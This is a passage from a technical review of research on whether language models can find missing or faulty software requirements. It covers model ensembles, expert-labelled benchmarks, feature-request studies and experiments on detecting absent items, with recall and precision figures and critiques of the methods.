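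Claude and Gemini produced every use case in the reference specification. A use case is one thing a user does with the system, such as applying for a refund. Every model except Gemini produced every workflow, but all four struggled with business rules. One rule in the reference lets students claim a rebate for days away if their reason is valid or the length of absence is within policy limits, and lets the caretaker override the limits when a student supplies extra documents. Those limits are house policy, a kind of knowledge that Breaux and Singhal expect models to lack.

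Some models, mainly Claude and DeepSeek, also produced relevant details that the reference lacked, which suggests that a second list can expose real omissions. However, this evidence comes from only one system, a dining hall, and it resembles many other booking and billing systems that could have been in a model's training data.

Fluent model-written requirements are not easy to review because an analyst cannot rely on clumsy wording to spot invented ones. *ReqBrain* (2025) fine-tuned a model to write requirements, and people could not reliably tell its output from human-written requirements. Raters also judged that the model's suggestions were missing from a given specification and would make it more complete. Such ratings do not measure recall, because raters see only what the model wrote.

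Omissions are easier to find when the document behind the requirements still exists. *REAgent* (2026) uses language-model agents to fix reported software problems. One agent compares the written requirements with the original report and treats any key information that appears only in the report as an omission. This method cannot find information that the report itself leaves out.

### Combining three models

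Kassab and AbdElhameed built a tool that combines the diagram method with DeepSeek Chat, GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They described it in *Detecting and Repairing Incomplete Software Requirements with Multi-LLM Ensembles*, which they presented at the ASE software engineering conference in 2025.

The tool has three language models each extract the requirements and background information from a specification, then draw a domain model. It merges their answers after each stage. In the external check, the models look for elements of the merged domain model and typical features of the field that no requirement covers, and write requirements to fill the gaps. In the internal check, they examine whether each functional requirement names an actor, an action and an object, and whether each requirement about a quality such as speed states the triggering event, the conditions, the response and a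 way to measure it. The analyst accepts, edits or rejects the final suggestions.

An ensemble can merge its models' suggestions in three ways. Majority voting keeps a suggestion if more than half of the models make it. Weighted voting keeps a suggestion if the models that made it have a high enough total weight. In fusion, one model reads the others' suggestions and reconciles them into a single list. In Kassab and AbdElhameed's tests, that model was GPT-4o Mini or Claude, each already a member of the ensemble.

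Suppose the models make four suggestions for the clinic. The tool gives GPT-4o Mini a weight of 0.45, Claude 0.30 and DeepSeek 0.20. The example assumes that a suggestion needs a total weight above 0.5.

| Suggestion | Made by | Majority | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients can move an appointment | all three | keep | 0.95, keep |
| Patients can get a receipt for their insurer | Claude, DeepSeek | keep | 0.50, drop |
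| A parent can book for a child | Claude | drop | 0.30, drop |
| Patients can give doctors star ratings | GPT-4o Mini | drop | 0.45, drop |

Both kinds of voting remove the star ratings, which the clinic never wanted, but they also remove the suggestion about parents. A gap that only one of three models finds can't win a majority, however serious it is. A model that fuses the suggestions based on their content could keep the one about parents and drop the star ratings, but it could also do the reverse.

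### What the ensemble found

Kassab and AbdElhameed removed high- and medium-priority requirements from four specifications: a methane monitoring system, a smart home, a patient-monitoring device and an Antarctic research station. They counted a removed requirement as found if the tool suggested something with the same meaning.

| Configuration | Average recall |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat alone | 18.6% |
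| GPT-4o Mini alone | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini and Claude, both must agree | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini and Claude, fusion | 78.6% |
| All three, weighted voting | 44.8% |
| All three, majority voting | 61.3% |
| All three, fusion by Claude | 75.2% |
| All three, fusion by GPT-4o Mini | 80.6% |

The low end of the paper's headline range for single models, "0–52%", is one result on one document, while the high end is Claude's average. GPT-4o Mini and Claude each exceeded that range on the methane specification, finding everything removed from it. The claim that the ensemble "consistently exceeded 75%" holds only for the two averages that use all three models with fusion. Recall for the best configuration varied so much between documents (a standard deviation of 15.3 points) that it must have fallen below 75% on at least one of them.

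The paper does not state how many requirements the researchers removed. The smallest numbers that fit the single-model percentages are 6, 8, 5 and 5 for the four documents, or 24 in total. If those are right, Claude alone found 13 and the best ensemble found 19. In a document with five removed requirements, finding one more raises the average over all four documents by five percentage points.

Some of the results are also hard to explain by merging alone. When a suggestion is kept only if both models make it, a pair cannot recover more than its weaker member does alone. Yet DeepSeek recovered 18.6% of the removed requirements alone, and DeepSeek and Claude recovered 49.0% under this rule. The fusion results are similarly hard to explain. On the third document, no single model recovered more than 20%, so two models' lists could contain at most 40% between them, but fusing GPT-4o Mini's and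 Claude's suggestions recovered 80%.

Kassab and AbdElhameed attribute the gain to models finding different omissions, but something else must have contributed. Each model in an ensemble works from a diagram that several models helped to draw, which may have prompted new suggestions. The fusing model may have added suggestions of its own, and the same model's answers also vary from run to run. Running one model three times and fusing the three lists would have helped to separate these effects from the benefit of using different models.

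The paper gives no ordinary precision figure. Both researchers judged every suggestion that matched no removed requirement, and called it plausible if it used concepts from the specification, addressed an unhandled situation and fitted the field. Average plausibility was between 95.6% and 100% in every configuration. This is much better than BERT's list, most of which was useless, but the test is also much easier to pass. For example, star ratings for doctors might well count as plausible even though the clinic would not want them. Without the number of suggestions, readers also cannot tell how much an analyst would have to read.

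### Ranking instead of voting

A suggestion that loses a vote could be ranked lower instead of discarded. Perez-Acuna, Martín and Yelmo (2026), in *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation*, tested this with security requirements for a system that tracks goods in a car factory. The models wrote requirements from a system description of about 5,300 words and ten templates based on ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard for security controls. They did not look for gaps in an existing specification.

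The researchers reused 24 runs of four models: Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen-2 72B, Mixtral 8×22B and GPT-4 Turbo. They had merged suggestions that meant the same thing, leaving 183 different candidates, of which experts had judged 72 valid and 111 invalid.

To rank them, let *y*ᵣ(*u*) be 1 if run *r* produced candidate *u* and 0 if it did not. The candidate's score is

*s*(*u*) = Σᵣ *w*ᵣ *y*ᵣ(*u*),

where *w*ᵣ is the weight of the run. In the simple version, all runs have equal weight, so the score depends only on how many runs produced the candidate. In the other version, called Naive-Bayes fusion, a run's weight depends on its model's record. If the model's runs contain a share *t* of the valid candidates and a share *f* of the invalid ones, the weight is

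*w* = log [*t*(1 − *f*) / (*f*(1 − *t*))].

For example, a model that produces 40% of the valid candidates and 10% of the invalid ones gets a weight of about 1.8. If it produced 30% of the invalid ones, its weight would be about 0.4.

The published scores imply roughly these counts:

| What the analyst reads | Items | Valid | Invalid | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average run of the best configuration | 35 | 31 | 4 | 43% | 89% |
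| Top 40, equal weights | 40 | 38 | 2 | 52% | 94% |
| Top 72, equal weights | 72 | 51 | 21 | 71% | 71% |
| Top 72, weights by record | 72 | 53 | 19 | 74% | 74% |
| Top 91, weights by record | 91 | 63 | 28 | 88% | 69% |
| Everything | 183 | 72 | 111 | 100% | 39% |

Pooling everything adds 41 valid requirements to what the best configuration finds in an average run, but it also adds 107 invalid ones. If the pooled list is ranked using weights by record, an analyst who reads only the top half finds 63 of the 72 valid requirements and rejects 28 invalid ones.

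The ranking works because valid candidates recur more often than invalid ones. Two runs of the same configuration shared, on average, 40% to 60% of all their combined candidates and 65% to 79% of the valid ones. Runs of different models overlapped less but followed the same pattern. Agreement is good evidence that a candidate is valid only if the models do not make the same mistakes.

Recall reached 100% partly because the answer key consists only of valid candidates from these runs and from human analysts. It contains 72 requirements, but configurations that the researchers left out had found six more valid ones, so there are at least 78. Weights based on a model's record require experts to have judged its earlier output. Perez-Acuna and colleagues found that the advantage held when they set the weights on some candidates and tested them on others, but all of those candidates came from the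 same factory system. Equal weights need no expert judgements and account for most of the improvement.

Ranking only partly helps with gaps that only one model finds. Many candidates came from a single run, and equal weights give all of them the same score, so valid and invalid ones are mixed together at the bottom of the list. Weighting models by their record separates these candidates only by which model produced them. The parent's booking would still be on the clinic's list, but an analyst who stopped reading early would not reach it.

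## How often do generative models agree with experts about what is missing?

When experts write the answer key, a detector's score measures its agreement with them. The largest test of this kind is the September 2026 benchmark by Shefa and colleagues. In a typical run, the best Anthropic model tested found a third of the faults on the experts' list. The best OpenAI model found almost half, but its false-alarm rate was twice as high. There is much less evidence on completeness, because the main test contains only two requirements that the experts judged incomplete.

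### How the benchmark works

The main set has 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station, taken from a NASA design competition. The second set has 20 requirements for a device that fetches books for people in wheelchairs. Trainee engineers with almost no background in requirements wrote the second set within 20 minutes, and the researchers used it to check whether the results held for weaker requirements.

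Three members of the research team, two of them with decades of experience, separately judged every requirement against seven INCOSE criteria. They then discussed their differences until they agreed on every judgement. Shefa and colleagues do not report how often the three disagreed before that discussion.

Five of the ten models were from OpenAI and five were from Anthropic. Each received the requirements, a description of the project, an account of how the system would operate, and a definition of each criterion, but no worked examples. For each requirement, the model listed the criteria it marked as violated, with a short explanation. Each model did this 100 times on each set. A program compared the models' marks with the experts' and ignored the explanations.

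The models judged each requirement separately. Under the INCOSE definition, a requirement is complete if it describes enough to meet the need behind it. In the clinic's specification, the blank in line 3 would count as a fault, but the missing line about parents would not, because there is no requirement to judge. The benchmark therefore tests whether models notice missing details, not whether they notice missing requirements.

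### A third of the faults, or almost half?

The abstract lists a median recall of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 11% for the best Anthropic model. But in the results section, Claude Opus 4.7 has a median recall of 33% with the same false-alarm rate, and GPT-5 has the 47% recall, with a false-alarm rate of 24%. The abstract seems to have combined the two models' results. The 33% is probably correct because it fits the other figures for Opus 4.7.

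The experts marked 30 faults in the NASA set. A typical run of Opus 4.7 found 10 of them and raised about 10 false flags, for a precision of 48%. The worst run found 4 faults and the best found 15.

The false-alarm rate makes the weakest models look more active than they were, because it counts ticks in the answer sheet's "no issues" box. The experts never ticked this box, since they found at least one fault in every requirement. A model that ticks it for all 13 requirements therefore gets 13 false alarms, or 15% of the 87 judgements where the experts left a blank. GPT-4o had a median recall of zero and a false-alarm rate of 15%, so its false alarms were probably mostly "no issues" ticks. The effect on Opus 4.7 was small because it ticked the box only about once per run.

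Repeated runs differ because models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Median recall stayed between 32% and 40%, with no steady trend. Even at 0, where the answers should vary least, single runs found from 20% to 50% of the faults, so a team that runs the check once can't tell whether it got a good run.

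Scores were higher on the trainees' requirements than on the NASA set. GPT-5's precision rose from 39% to 97% and its recall from 47% to 61%, though Opus 4.7's recall barely changed, from 33% to 35%. Precision rose partly because faults were more common. The published rates imply that about 58% of the judgements on the trainees' set were faults, compared with 26% on the NASA set. With the same recall and false-alarm rate as on the NASA set, GPT-5's precision would still have risen to about 73%. The rest of the rise came from a drop in false alarms, from 24% to 3%. Shefa and colleagues think that models do better when faults are obvious, and they expect real projects to be more like the NASA set.

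### Completeness, necessity and correctness

The table shows the median results for Opus 4.7 on the NASA set. The fault counts under each criterion are calculated from the published rates.

| Criterion | What a fault means | Faults | Missed | Sound requirements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming | breaks the rules for writing requirements | 10 | 50% | 67% |
| Correct | misstates the need behind it | 9 | 89% | 0% |
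| Unambiguous | has more than one possible reading | 4 | 50% | 33% |
| Complete | lacks detail that the need calls for | 2 | 50% | 9% |
| Appropriate | has the wrong level of detail | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| Singular | combines several requirements | 2 | 50% | 18% |
| Necessary | serves no need | 1 | 100% | 17% |

The overall recall of 33% mostly reflects style and correctness, which account for 19 of the 30 faults, while completeness accounts for two. Opus 4.7 found neither, one or both of the two completeness faults, depending on the run, and missed 59% of them on average. It also flagged an average of 1.4 of the 11 sound requirements as incomplete. Only about one in three of its completeness flags agreed with the experts.

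Necessity and correctness are different because a requirement can be unnecessary or incorrect and still read well. Suppose the clinic decides to accept cancellations up to 48 hours before an appointment. Line 2, which says 24 hours, is then incorrect, but nothing in the sentence shows this. Completeness can be judged only partly from the text. The blank in line 3 is visible, but a reader would have to know the clinic's needs to see that line 5 should exempt patients who miss an appointment because of an emergency.

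Shefa and colleagues group completeness with necessity and correctness as criteria that require knowledge of the whole project, unlike ambiguity and conformity to writing rules, which a reader can mostly judge from the sentence. The results for correctness support this grouping, since a typical run found one fault in nine. The results for necessity are much weaker evidence, because Opus 4.7 missed the same single requirement 100 times and typically called two of the other 12 unnecessary. Completeness is hard to place in either group because it had only two faults.

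It is also unclear how much the faults mattered. The experts found fault with all 13 NASA requirements, even though the requirements were good enough to build from. The benchmark records only whether a fault exists, not how serious it is, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Newer models

Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) followed up in *MARQ* by testing two later models on the same 13 requirements, using the same experts' answers. The table combines the two studies.

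| Model | Released | Median recall | Range over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% | 20–63% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 27% | 13–67% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 40% | 17–57% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% | 13–63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | later in 2026 | 65% | 37–83% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 3% | 3–3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 13% | 7–20% |
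| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 10% | 7–17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 27% | 17–43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 33% | 13–50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | later in 2026 | 63% | 50–67% |

Progress was uneven, especially at OpenAI, where three successive releases did worse than GPT-5. Anthropic's models improved, apart from one small decline. The benchmark's conclusion that a newer model is not necessarily better holds for any single upgrade. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found far more faults than any of the ten earlier models, so the benchmark's figures were out of date within months.

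Some of that gain came from flagging more. The false-alarm rate was 26% for Opus 5 and 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The follow-up dropped an unused "unsure" column from the answer sheet, which raises these rates slightly. Calculated the same way, Opus 4.7's rate would be about 13%. The later models still had higher F1 scores, which are high only when precision and recall are both high. They scored 0.55 and 0.52, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5, the best of the first ten. Neither study covers the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

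### Giving the model the experts' rules

The follow-up mainly tested MARQ, a program that adds the experts' rules to the prompt. One team member wrote down the reasoning the experts had used to judge requirements, added guidance from INCOSE and textbooks, and turned it all into general rules for each criterion, which another member reviewed. The prompt gives the rules as a checklist under each definition, and a requirement that breaks any of them fails the criterion.

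The researchers ran each of three models 100 times with the rules and 100 times without them. The third model, Gemma 3 12B, is small enough for a company to run on its own computers.

| Model and prompt | Recall, all criteria | False alarms, all criteria | Incomplete requirements missed | Complete requirements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 26% | 0% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5 with rules | 83% | 11% | 50% | 9% |
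| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% | 34% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with rules | 90% | 41% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B with rules | 57% | 20% | 100% | 0% |

Overall, the rules helped every model. With them, Opus 5 found more faults and raised fewer false alarms, and its worst run had a higher F1 score than its best run without them. GPT-5.6 Sol found more faults but also raised more false alarms, and its recall varied much less from run to run.

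The results on completeness were quite different. Without the rules, Opus 5 typically called 10 of the 13 requirements incomplete, including the two that the experts had marked. With the rules, it typically found one of the two and wrongly flagged one other, the same result as Opus 4.7 without them. GPT-5.6 Sol called practically every requirement incomplete in both conditions, so its perfect recall is no use to an analyst. Gemma, the weakest model overall, had the best median results without the rules but missed both incomplete requirements when given the rules.

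Any requirement could include more detail, so a checker has to decide how much is enough. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 seem to differ in how much detail they expect at least as much as in how well they recognize gaps. The rules brought Opus 5's standard closer to the experts', but there were only two incomplete requirements, so missing one raises the miss rate from 0 to 50%.

The rules helped most with necessity and correctness. Without them, Opus 5 missed the unnecessary requirement in nearly every run and typically missed eight of the nine correctness faults. With them, it always found the unnecessary requirement and typically found all nine correctness faults. This suggests that much of the earlier failure came from not knowing how these experts apply the criteria, since a generic checklist would probably have helped less if the models had been unable to understand the project.

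However, the same panel produced both the rules and the answer key. Shefa and colleagues point out that the rules never mention the NASA project, and they argue that such a tool is meant to reproduce a panel's judgement. This is a reasonable goal for a company that wants to apply its own experts' standards consistently. But the study did not test the rules on other requirements or against other experts, so the gain may be partly specific to this panel and these 13 requirements.

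### Older and narrower comparisons

Earlier results are mostly of historical interest. Shefa and colleagues cite a 2024 case study by Mahbub and colleagues, in which GPT-4's precision ranged from 41% to 61% across cases. The 61% figure matches the study's result for incompleteness, so the range may reflect different types of defect as well as different cases. Precision also doesn't measure how many gaps GPT-4 missed.

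*Using LLMs in Software Requirements Specifications* (Krishna, Gaur and colleagues, 2024) compared the ratings of GPT-4 and the open model CodeLlama with those of four human reviewers. The models rated each requirement for a university's student-club website from 1 to 5. On average, GPT-4 was within one point of the human reviewers in most cases, while CodeLlama was often much harsher and skipped three requirements.

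This agreement may mean less than it seems. The paper prints GPT-4's ratings for five requirements, and four of them have identical scores: 3 for unambiguity, 4 for understandability, 5 for correctness and 3 for verifiability. The human averages for unambiguity on those four ranged from 1.75 to 4. A rater that always answers 3 will usually be within a point or so of the average without distinguishing good requirements from bad ones. Krishna and colleagues also did not ask the models to rate completeness. Only the human reviewers rated it, for whole documents.

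In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (August 2026), Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues scored completeness, but for specifications that models wrote. Five small open models turned app reviews into requirements, and one of the researchers rated how much of the reviewers' feedback each specification covered. The reported average is 4.0 out of 5, although the 25 scores in the table average about 3.7. They acknowledge that nobody checked the rater's reliability. A model that covers most of the feedback in its own draft may still be poor at finding gaps in somebody else's.

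### Feature requests that all look incomplete

A larger sample of incomplete texts comes from open-source software, where users request new features in short, informal messages. In *Demystifying Feature Requests*, K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues (2025) collected 476 requests from the social network Mastodon and the messaging app Signal. Two of the researchers annotated 100 of them, spending 15 to 20 minutes on each, and judged 57 to be incomplete.

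The researchers set aside some of the requests as examples for prompts and tested GPT-4o on the other 70, of which 40 were incomplete. Without examples, it had a recall of 100% and a precision of 57.1%. It must therefore have flagged every request, complete or not, because 40 is 57.1% of 70. With six examples in the prompt, precision rose to 58.8% and recall fell to 98.1%, so GPT-4o was still flagging about 67 of the 70.

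The researchers then reread the 30 requests that GPT-4o had flagged contrary to their annotations. Four were bug reports. For the other 26, they found the model's suggestions reasonable and concluded that the annotators might have overlooked some details. Many of the suggestions concerned privacy or qualities such as performance, which ordinary users seldom think to specify.

If all 26 flags were right, GPT-4o's precision would be 94% instead of 57%. But 66 of the 70 requests would then be incomplete, so a detector that flagged every request would be right 94% of the time without helping anyone decide which requests need attention. Developers need to know which gaps would change what they build, and neither precision figure measures that.

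The second reading could also only raise precision, because the researchers reread just the flags that disagreed with the key. They could see the model's suggestions as they did so, and a plausible suggestion is easy to accept. A fairer check would mix the model's flags with the annotators' and ask new experts to judge them all without knowing which came from the model.

GPT-4o and the annotators may also have agreed less than the 100% recall suggests. The researchers used a program to compare the missing details that the model listed with those the annotators had described, and the similarity scores were below 0.27, where 1 means the same meaning. On review, the researchers still judged that the model had identified the missing details in the 40 incomplete requests. These results are hard to reconcile unless the program handled short descriptions badly or the researchers accepted details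 that differed from their own.

### How much can experts disagree?

The two annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a request was incomplete. K C and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.65 for the first 20 requests, 0.40 for the next 50 and 0.87 for the last 30. If each annotator marked about 57% of requests as incomplete, a kappa of 0.40 means they disagreed on about three in ten requests.

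Disagreement of this size limits the precision that any detector can be expected to reach. Suppose that two experts each flag a share *p* of the places in a document and disagree about a share *d*. If the disagreements split evenly, half of them are flags that only the first expert raised. Scored against the second expert's list, the first has

precision = 1 − *d* / (2*p*).

For the 50 requests with the lowest agreement, this gives about 74%. The limit drops quickly when gaps are rare. If two experts each flag 10 places out of 100 and agree on 90 of the 100, each has a precision of only 50% when scored against the other. A model with 50% precision would be no worse than a second expert.

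This makes the 48% precision of Opus 4.7 hard to interpret. If the three experts in the benchmark nearly always agreed before their discussion, the model performs far worse than they do. If they often disagreed, some of its false flags may be issues that an expert also raised and then dropped. Consensus produces a cleaner answer key, but the experts' early disagreements would show how much of the measured error is due to the model.

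Experts in different jobs also notice different gaps. K C and colleagues interviewed seven developers who had contributed to Signal and asked them to examine three of the annotated requests. One request was for a way to see when a text message had arrived. The annotators had marked two ambiguous words in it. Several developers thought it lacked details about the user interface, which the annotations never mentioned, while others found it clear. For a request to add a PDF viewer, the developers also asked about security and whether the feature suited the app. A model that raised any of these points could lose precision when scored against the annotators' labels but gain it when scored against the developers' answers.

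Scoring by category adds another source of error, because readers may label the same problem differently. If the experts marked the clinic's undefined "standard fee" incomplete and a model marked it ambiguous, the benchmark by Shefa and colleagues would record a miss and a false alarm, even though both had noticed that the fee was undefined. The scoring program also ignores explanations, so a model that calls a requirement incomplete for a bad reason gets full credit if the experts marked it incomplete for a good one.

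## Why do models miss absent items more often than wrong ones?

A wrong requirement is a sentence in the document, so a reviewer can read it and ask whether it is correct. If the clinic's specification let patients give doctors star ratings, the receptionist would strike that line out. To notice that the line about parents is missing, she has to think of parents herself and then check whether the document mentions them.

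Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, give an argument for this that applies to people as well as models. Suppose a reviewer always knows whether a given requirement belongs in a specification, but considers only the requirements that somebody names. Two clinics have the same five-line specification. The first clinic needs nothing else, while the second also treats children, whose parents must be able to book. The reviewer gives the same five answers about both specifications, so the answers cannot show which one is complete. They would differ only if somebody asked about parents. A wrong line is easier to find, because the reviewer only has to be asked about each of the five lines.

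The argument proves only that a limited review cannot guarantee that nothing is missing. Reviewers may still notice many omissions, and only experiments can show how many they notice.

### Finding deleted lines

The simplest experiment gives the model both the complete text and the shortened one. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from each of 4,302 documents, showed 14 models both versions, and asked for exactly the missing lines. The documents were poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, number sequences (such as 117, 121, 125), and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code).

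The researchers scored the answers by F1, so a model could not succeed by copying out everything. Copying a whole poem would give perfect recall but a precision of 10%, for an F1 of about 18%. On poems, Qwen2.5-72B barely beat that, with 19.0%, and Mixtral 8x7B fell far short of it, with 4.9%. These were the scores of some stronger models when the benchmark came out in June 2025:

| Model | Average | Pull requests | Numbers | Poems |
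|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2% | 30.9% | 95.4% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6% | 40.0% | 96.0% | 72.7% |
| o3-mini | 60.7% | 38.9% | 78.1% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 36.2% | 57.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 39.4% | 48.1% | 38.4% |

A simple program that compares the two versions would get everything right. Three models did much better when Fu and colleagues inserted text from the Harry Potter books instead of deleting lines. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on pull requests, compared with 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on pull requests when lines were deleted. A line about Harry Potter stands out in a code change, though, so this comparison probably exaggerates the difference between finding added and deleted lines.

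Models also scored lower on poems and numbers when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that when many lines are deleted, several in a row are often missing, and a model can copy these out in one stretch, whereas scattered gaps keep interrupting it. If the pattern carries over to specifications, missing items would be hardest to find in one that is nearly complete.

### Is attention the reason?

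Fu and colleagues propose that the cause is attention, the mechanism current language models use to determine which parts of a text matter for the next word. Each word in the input has a list of numbers called a key. To produce the next word, the model computes another list, the query, and gives most weight to the words whose keys match it best. A query can match the keys of an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the shortened document to match.

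To test this, researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score, without reasoning, rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

This is weaker evidence than the size of the gains suggests. The markers show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help people as well as models. The prompt also includes the complete version, where the deleted lines still have keys, so a model could in principle find them by looking for lines that have no match in the edited version. Even with every gap marked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 64.9% on pull requests. The experiment supports attention as no more than an initial hypothesis and one aspect of the problem, which is how Fu and colleagues present it.

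### Newer models on the same task

Newer models have since replaced the ones in that table, but published results for them are patchy. In June 2026, the leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed the original 14 models, with a top score of 71.2%.

In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the deleted-line task to study how stray spaces inside words affect GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. They say the task still "operates far from ceiling". On pull requests, all three models were nearly perfect at finding inserted lines, even though these lines imitated the surrounding code. The advantage of insertions therefore does not depend on using out-of-place text, such as lines from Harry Potter.

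Tong and colleagues also inserted a single space near the start of some words in pull requests. The more words they changed, the higher all three models scored on finding deleted lines, even though the spaces didn't mark where lines were missing. Part of the difficulty with code therefore seems to come from long unbroken names, such as getUserByEmailAndPassword, rather than from absence. None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026.

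### Judging one item and writing the whole list

A deleted-line test still asks the model to compare two texts. Chen and colleagues remove the comparison and study two tasks that draw on the same knowledge. Let *S* be the set of all correct answers, such as every requirement the clinic needs. In judging, the model sees one candidate and decides whether it belongs to *S*. In writing, the model has to produce the whole set. If it writes the set *W*, its score is

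F1 = 2|*W* ∩ *S*| / (|*W*| + |*S*|),

where the bars mean the number of items. If the clinic needs ten requirements and a model writes six of them plus two that nobody wants, its F1 is 12/18, or 0.67. Chen and colleagues score the judgements by F1 as well, so they can subtract one score from the other and call the difference the gap.

Their cleanest experiment uses 240 lists of 15 English words, each with a simple rule such as "contains a double letter". The prompt contains both the words and the rule, so the model needs no outside knowledge, and a program can work out the complete answer. They ran four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, without reasoning. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

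| Size | Writing the list | Judging each word | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.340 |
| 7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.252 |
| 14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.286 |
| 72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | 0.286 |

Larger models wrote better lists, but the gap stopped shrinking. In a similar test with numbers, using rules such as "divisible by 3", models scored 0.94 to 1.00 on judging and 0.66 to 0.79 on writing.

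The models had no trouble with the rules themselves, but they did badly at applying a rule to 15 words in a single pass. When asked to write the rule as a short Python function instead of listing the words, the three smaller models scored between 0.978 and 0.999.

Omission explains only part of this. In one variant of the test, 42% of the words the 3B model wrote were not on the list. In another, a version of the 7B model without instruction training wrote 8.5 words per list, while the correct lists averaged 4.9. Models writing a set can both leave out correct items and add wrong ones, and the difference between the two kinds of error shows up mainly when somebody reviews the result.

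### Two words too many, two words too few

For the review test, Chen and colleagues took 240 groups of synonyms from WordNet, each with three to eight words. They showed a model three versions of each group: intact, with two wrong words added, and with two correct words removed. The model had to name any words that should be removed or added.

| Reviewer | Extra words caught | Wrong removals per intact list | Missing words recovered | Wrong additions per intact list | Caught ÷ recovered |
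|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.706 | 2.06 | 0.100 | 1.10 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.860 | 1.83 | 0.148 | 1.18 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.860 | 1.09 | 0.375 | 5.46 | 2.3 |

The two smaller models caught planted extra words six to seven times as often as they recovered planted omissions. The 72B model recovered more of the missing words, but it also proposed over five wrong additions for every list that needed none. A model can report that something is missing without being able to identify it. GPT-4o flagged every feature request as incomplete, and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged practically every NASA requirement.

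The ratio of seven probably overstates how well the 7B model detects wrong words. It struck two correct words from each intact list, a quarter to two thirds of the words, so it would have caught many of the planted words by chance. Some of the planted words may also be real synonyms that WordNet lacks.

GPT-5.1 was more balanced, catching 86% of the extra words and recovering 57% of the missing ones on synonyms. On lists with a mechanical rule, where it could see all 15 candidate words, it caught 94% and recovered 64%. But it also proposed additions to 54% of the intact rule lists and 84% of the intact synonym lists. Chen and colleagues subtract false-alarm rates like these from the detection rates. On the rule lists, this leaves 0.30 for extra words and 0.09 for missing ones, and the 0.09 is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. On the synonyms, it leaves −0.27 for missing words.

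That subtraction seems too harsh, because the model must name a particular missing word to succeed, while any addition counts as a false alarm. A reviewer who added random dictionary words to every list would score close to −1, and GPT-5.1 scored far higher. In the raw figures, GPT-5.1 still missed more absent words than wrong ones on both kinds of list, and a user would have to reject a great many needless additions.

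### What narrows the gap

Test-time reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, nearly closed the gap on the rule lists. GPT-5.1's writing score rose from 0.673 to 0.976, and its gap fell from 0.259 to 0.008. Chen and colleagues think the model uses these steps to apply the rule to one word at a time, which would turn the writing task into 15 judgments.

Reasoning helped less reliably when the models wrote test suites. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. Nobody can list every correct program for a task, so a suite defines correctness by which programs it accepts. The researchers tested suites for 164 programming problems on 1,560 correct and 904 incorrect programs. Without reasoning, the Qwen2.5 models judged single programs with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90, but their suites accepted only 19% to 42% of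 the correct programs.

| Task | Model | Gap without reasoning | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that fit a rule | GPT-5.1 | 0.259 | 0.008 |
| Words that fit a rule | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| Test suites | GPT-5.1 | 0.309 | 0.441 |
| Test suites | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.274 | 0.096 |

With reasoning, Opus 4.8's test suites accepted 79% of correct programs, up from 49%. GPT-5.1's accepted 32%, down from 39%, a drop that could be chance on 80 problems. The word lists come with a rule that the model only has to apply. A test writer has to work out what a program should do from a description and a few examples, which is much closer to reading a requirement.

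Simpler remedies helped less. Four wordings of the prompt changed the 14B model's scores, but none closed the gap. A form with a box to tick for each of the 15 words raised the model's writing score from 0.396 to 0.528, still well below its judging score of 0.761. Chen and colleagues also had models write a list ten times, pool the answers and judge each pooled item. The pools contained at most 55% of the correct items, and the final lists were no better overall than those from a single attempt. Pooling worked better for Perez-Acuna and colleagues, who ranked candidates by how often they recurred instead of asking a model to judge its own suggestions.

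### Discarding checkers that reject a right answer

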